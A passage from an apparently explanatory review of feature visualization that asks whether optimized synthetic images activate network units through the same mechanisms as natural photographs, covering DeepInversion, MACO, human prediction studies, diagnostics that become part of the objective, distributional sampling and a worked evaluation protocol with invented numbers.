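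Yin and colleagues also trained new networks on the synthesized images, using the original network's outputs as labels, and tested them on real photographs. If the images got their labels only through pathways that photographs never activate, the new networks should learn little that applies to photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, networks trained on images from an unconstrained search reached about 13% accuracy, barely above chance. Penalties on the pixels raised accuracy to between 30% and 40%, and matching the layer statistics raised it to between 84% and 91%.

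DeepInversion provides the best available evidence that constraining the internal state brings processing closer to normal, though the evidence concerns whole collections of images rather than individual ones. On ImageNet, a new network reached 68.0% accuracy when trained with DeepInversion's images and 76.1% with real ones. It reached only 64.0% with pictures from BigGAN, an image generator, although those pictures score far higher on a standard measure of image quality, so more realistic pictures were not better for training. The variety of the images also affects accuracy, so the remaining gap between DeepInversion's images and real ones need not come from a difference in mechanism.

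None of these evaluations identifies the connections that drive the target. No published study appears to have compared the causal pathways of constrained images with those of photographs.

### What people learn from synthesized images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether synthesized images help people predict a network's responses. Participants saw reference images for one channel of Inception-V1, then chose which of two photographs would strongly activate that channel. The synthesized reference images came from a method that already used constraints to make them readable.

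Participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesized references and in 92% with natural ones. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance (50%). With a single strongly activating reference, it was 65% for synthesized images and 73% for natural ones. Natural images were better in most layers, and experts had no clear advantage over lay people. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same overall result.

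The 82% score for synthesized images shows that they contain real information about what activates the channel on photographs. The higher score for photographs shows that they are the better guide for this task, but not that synthesized images work through a different mechanism. The images to be judged were all photographs, which are easier to match with other photographs, and an unfamiliar style may confuse a person without affecting the network. Even a score of 92% for synthesized images would not have proved that the mechanism was the same, because an image could show the right features and still get much of its activation from a hidden pathway.

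Better constraints can make synthesized images more useful to people. In a similar test with 174 participants, Fel and colleagues found that MACO's images improved predictions for output units, whereas images from the older Fourier method were not significantly better than no images. This test has the same limitation about mechanism.

### When a diagnostic becomes part of the objective

When a score is part of the objective, a good value mainly shows that the optimizer succeeded in optimizing it. Görgün and colleagues' results for another classifier, DenseNet121, illustrate this. One of their measures was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of a network's late-layer activations on synthesized and real images, with lower values being better.

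| Images | Intended label from DenseNet121 | FID | Recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 100% | 0.20 | 10.0% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 0.27 | 58.7% |
| MACO | 9.2% | 1.80 | 9.3% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 70.6% |

DeepInversion has the best values in the first two columns, but CLIP recognizes only a tenth of its images. DeepInversion explicitly optimizes for the label, and its penalty on means and variances is closely related to FID. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID also favours their own method. Neither method used CLIP in its search, so CLIP is a more independent check, although it tests whether an image is recognizable and not which mechanism the classifier uses.

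The same caution applies to text. Low perplexity is weak evidence that a prompt from EPO is natural, because EPO penalizes high cross-entropy. Liu and Chen penalized later-layer activity in GPT-2, and this was convincing only because they could switch off the planted pathway and check the result.

In the limiting case, a search alters an input only to produce a particular internal state. Sabour and colleagues used such a search to match a picture's internal state to that of an unrelated guide image. Depending on the network, the altered picture and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% to 91% of pairs, so a diagnostic based on distances at the matched layer would not flag the altered picture. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) confirms that such pairs are easy to construct for standard networks.

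Checks outside the objective did reveal the manipulation. The altered picture's lower-layer activations still resembled the original's, and other networks usually did not give it the guide's label. A different layer or network can therefore be a useful check, but only if the search does not optimize for it too.

Recent image encoders have a similar weakness. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) made almost blank images that had a higher average similarity to a class description than real photographs of that class did (0.33 versus 0.27), as measured by OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. When they blended such an image with a photograph, the similarity often fell below that of either image alone. They infer that the two images reach the target by distinct routes through the space of possible images. That is compatible with a difference in mechanism, but they did not examine which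 internal units were responsible. Blending two ordinary photographs would be a useful control, because that might also lower the similarity.

### Why a perfect model of natural images would not be enough

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the search for a single best image with sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of an image in the natural distribution and s(x) the activation of the target. They look for the distribution q that reaches a required average activation while staying as close as possible to p. The solution is

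q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β is larger when the required activation is higher. In practice, a diffusion model, the kind of generator that Stable Diffusion is, stands in for p.

If p were exact, every sample would be a possible natural input, and the formula would change only how often each one occurs. But changing those frequencies can make a rare mechanism the usual one. The table shows the results of applying the formula to the toy network, using its exact natural distribution.

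| β | Average output | Inputs on which the gap unit fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (natural inputs) | 0.4 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2% |
| 4 | 12 | 94% |

The gap unit takes over because, once the gap unit passes its threshold, its output rises five times as fast as the h1 unit's. The samples at β = 4 follow every rule of the natural distribution, but they would be misleading about how the network usually produces its output.

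Comparisons of mechanism should use synthesized and natural inputs that produce similar levels of activation. Optimized inputs often produce higher activation than natural ones. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which applies feature visualization to a model of brain responses, an optimized image activated the modelled face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face.

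### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether MACO's images activate a hidden unit in an image classifier through the unit's usual mechanism. The numbers below are invented.

1. **Choose the natural examples.** The researcher collects the 2,000 photographs that activate the unit most strongly and splits them at random. One half is the reference set, and the other shows how much natural inputs vary.
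2. **Synthesize with one constraint.** The program runs MACO from 50 random starts and stops each run when the activation reaches 10, the median for the photographs.
3. **Apply a diagnostic that the search did not use.** MACO fixes Fourier magnitudes, so the researcher measures rank correlation with the reference photographs in a middle layer. The held-out photographs mostly score between 0.45 and 0.75, and the synthesized images average 0.52. They pass.
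4. **Run a causal check.** The researcher clamps all units in earlier layers to their ranges on the reference photographs and measures the activation again. It falls from 10 to 9.6 for held-out photographs with that activation, but from 10 to 3 for the synthesized images.

The synthesized images pass the third step, but most of their activation comes from activity outside the natural ranges. Patching the units with the largest excess, one group at a time, would help show whether that activity reflects a hidden pathway or an exaggerated natural mechanism. If the activation had stayed near 9.6, it might still have come from an unusual combination of ordinary values, and the researcher could have tested whether the circuit for the photographs also supports the synthesized images.

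If the researcher then adjusts the constraint until the images also pass the clamping test in the fourth step, that test becomes part of the search, and the final images need a new causal check.
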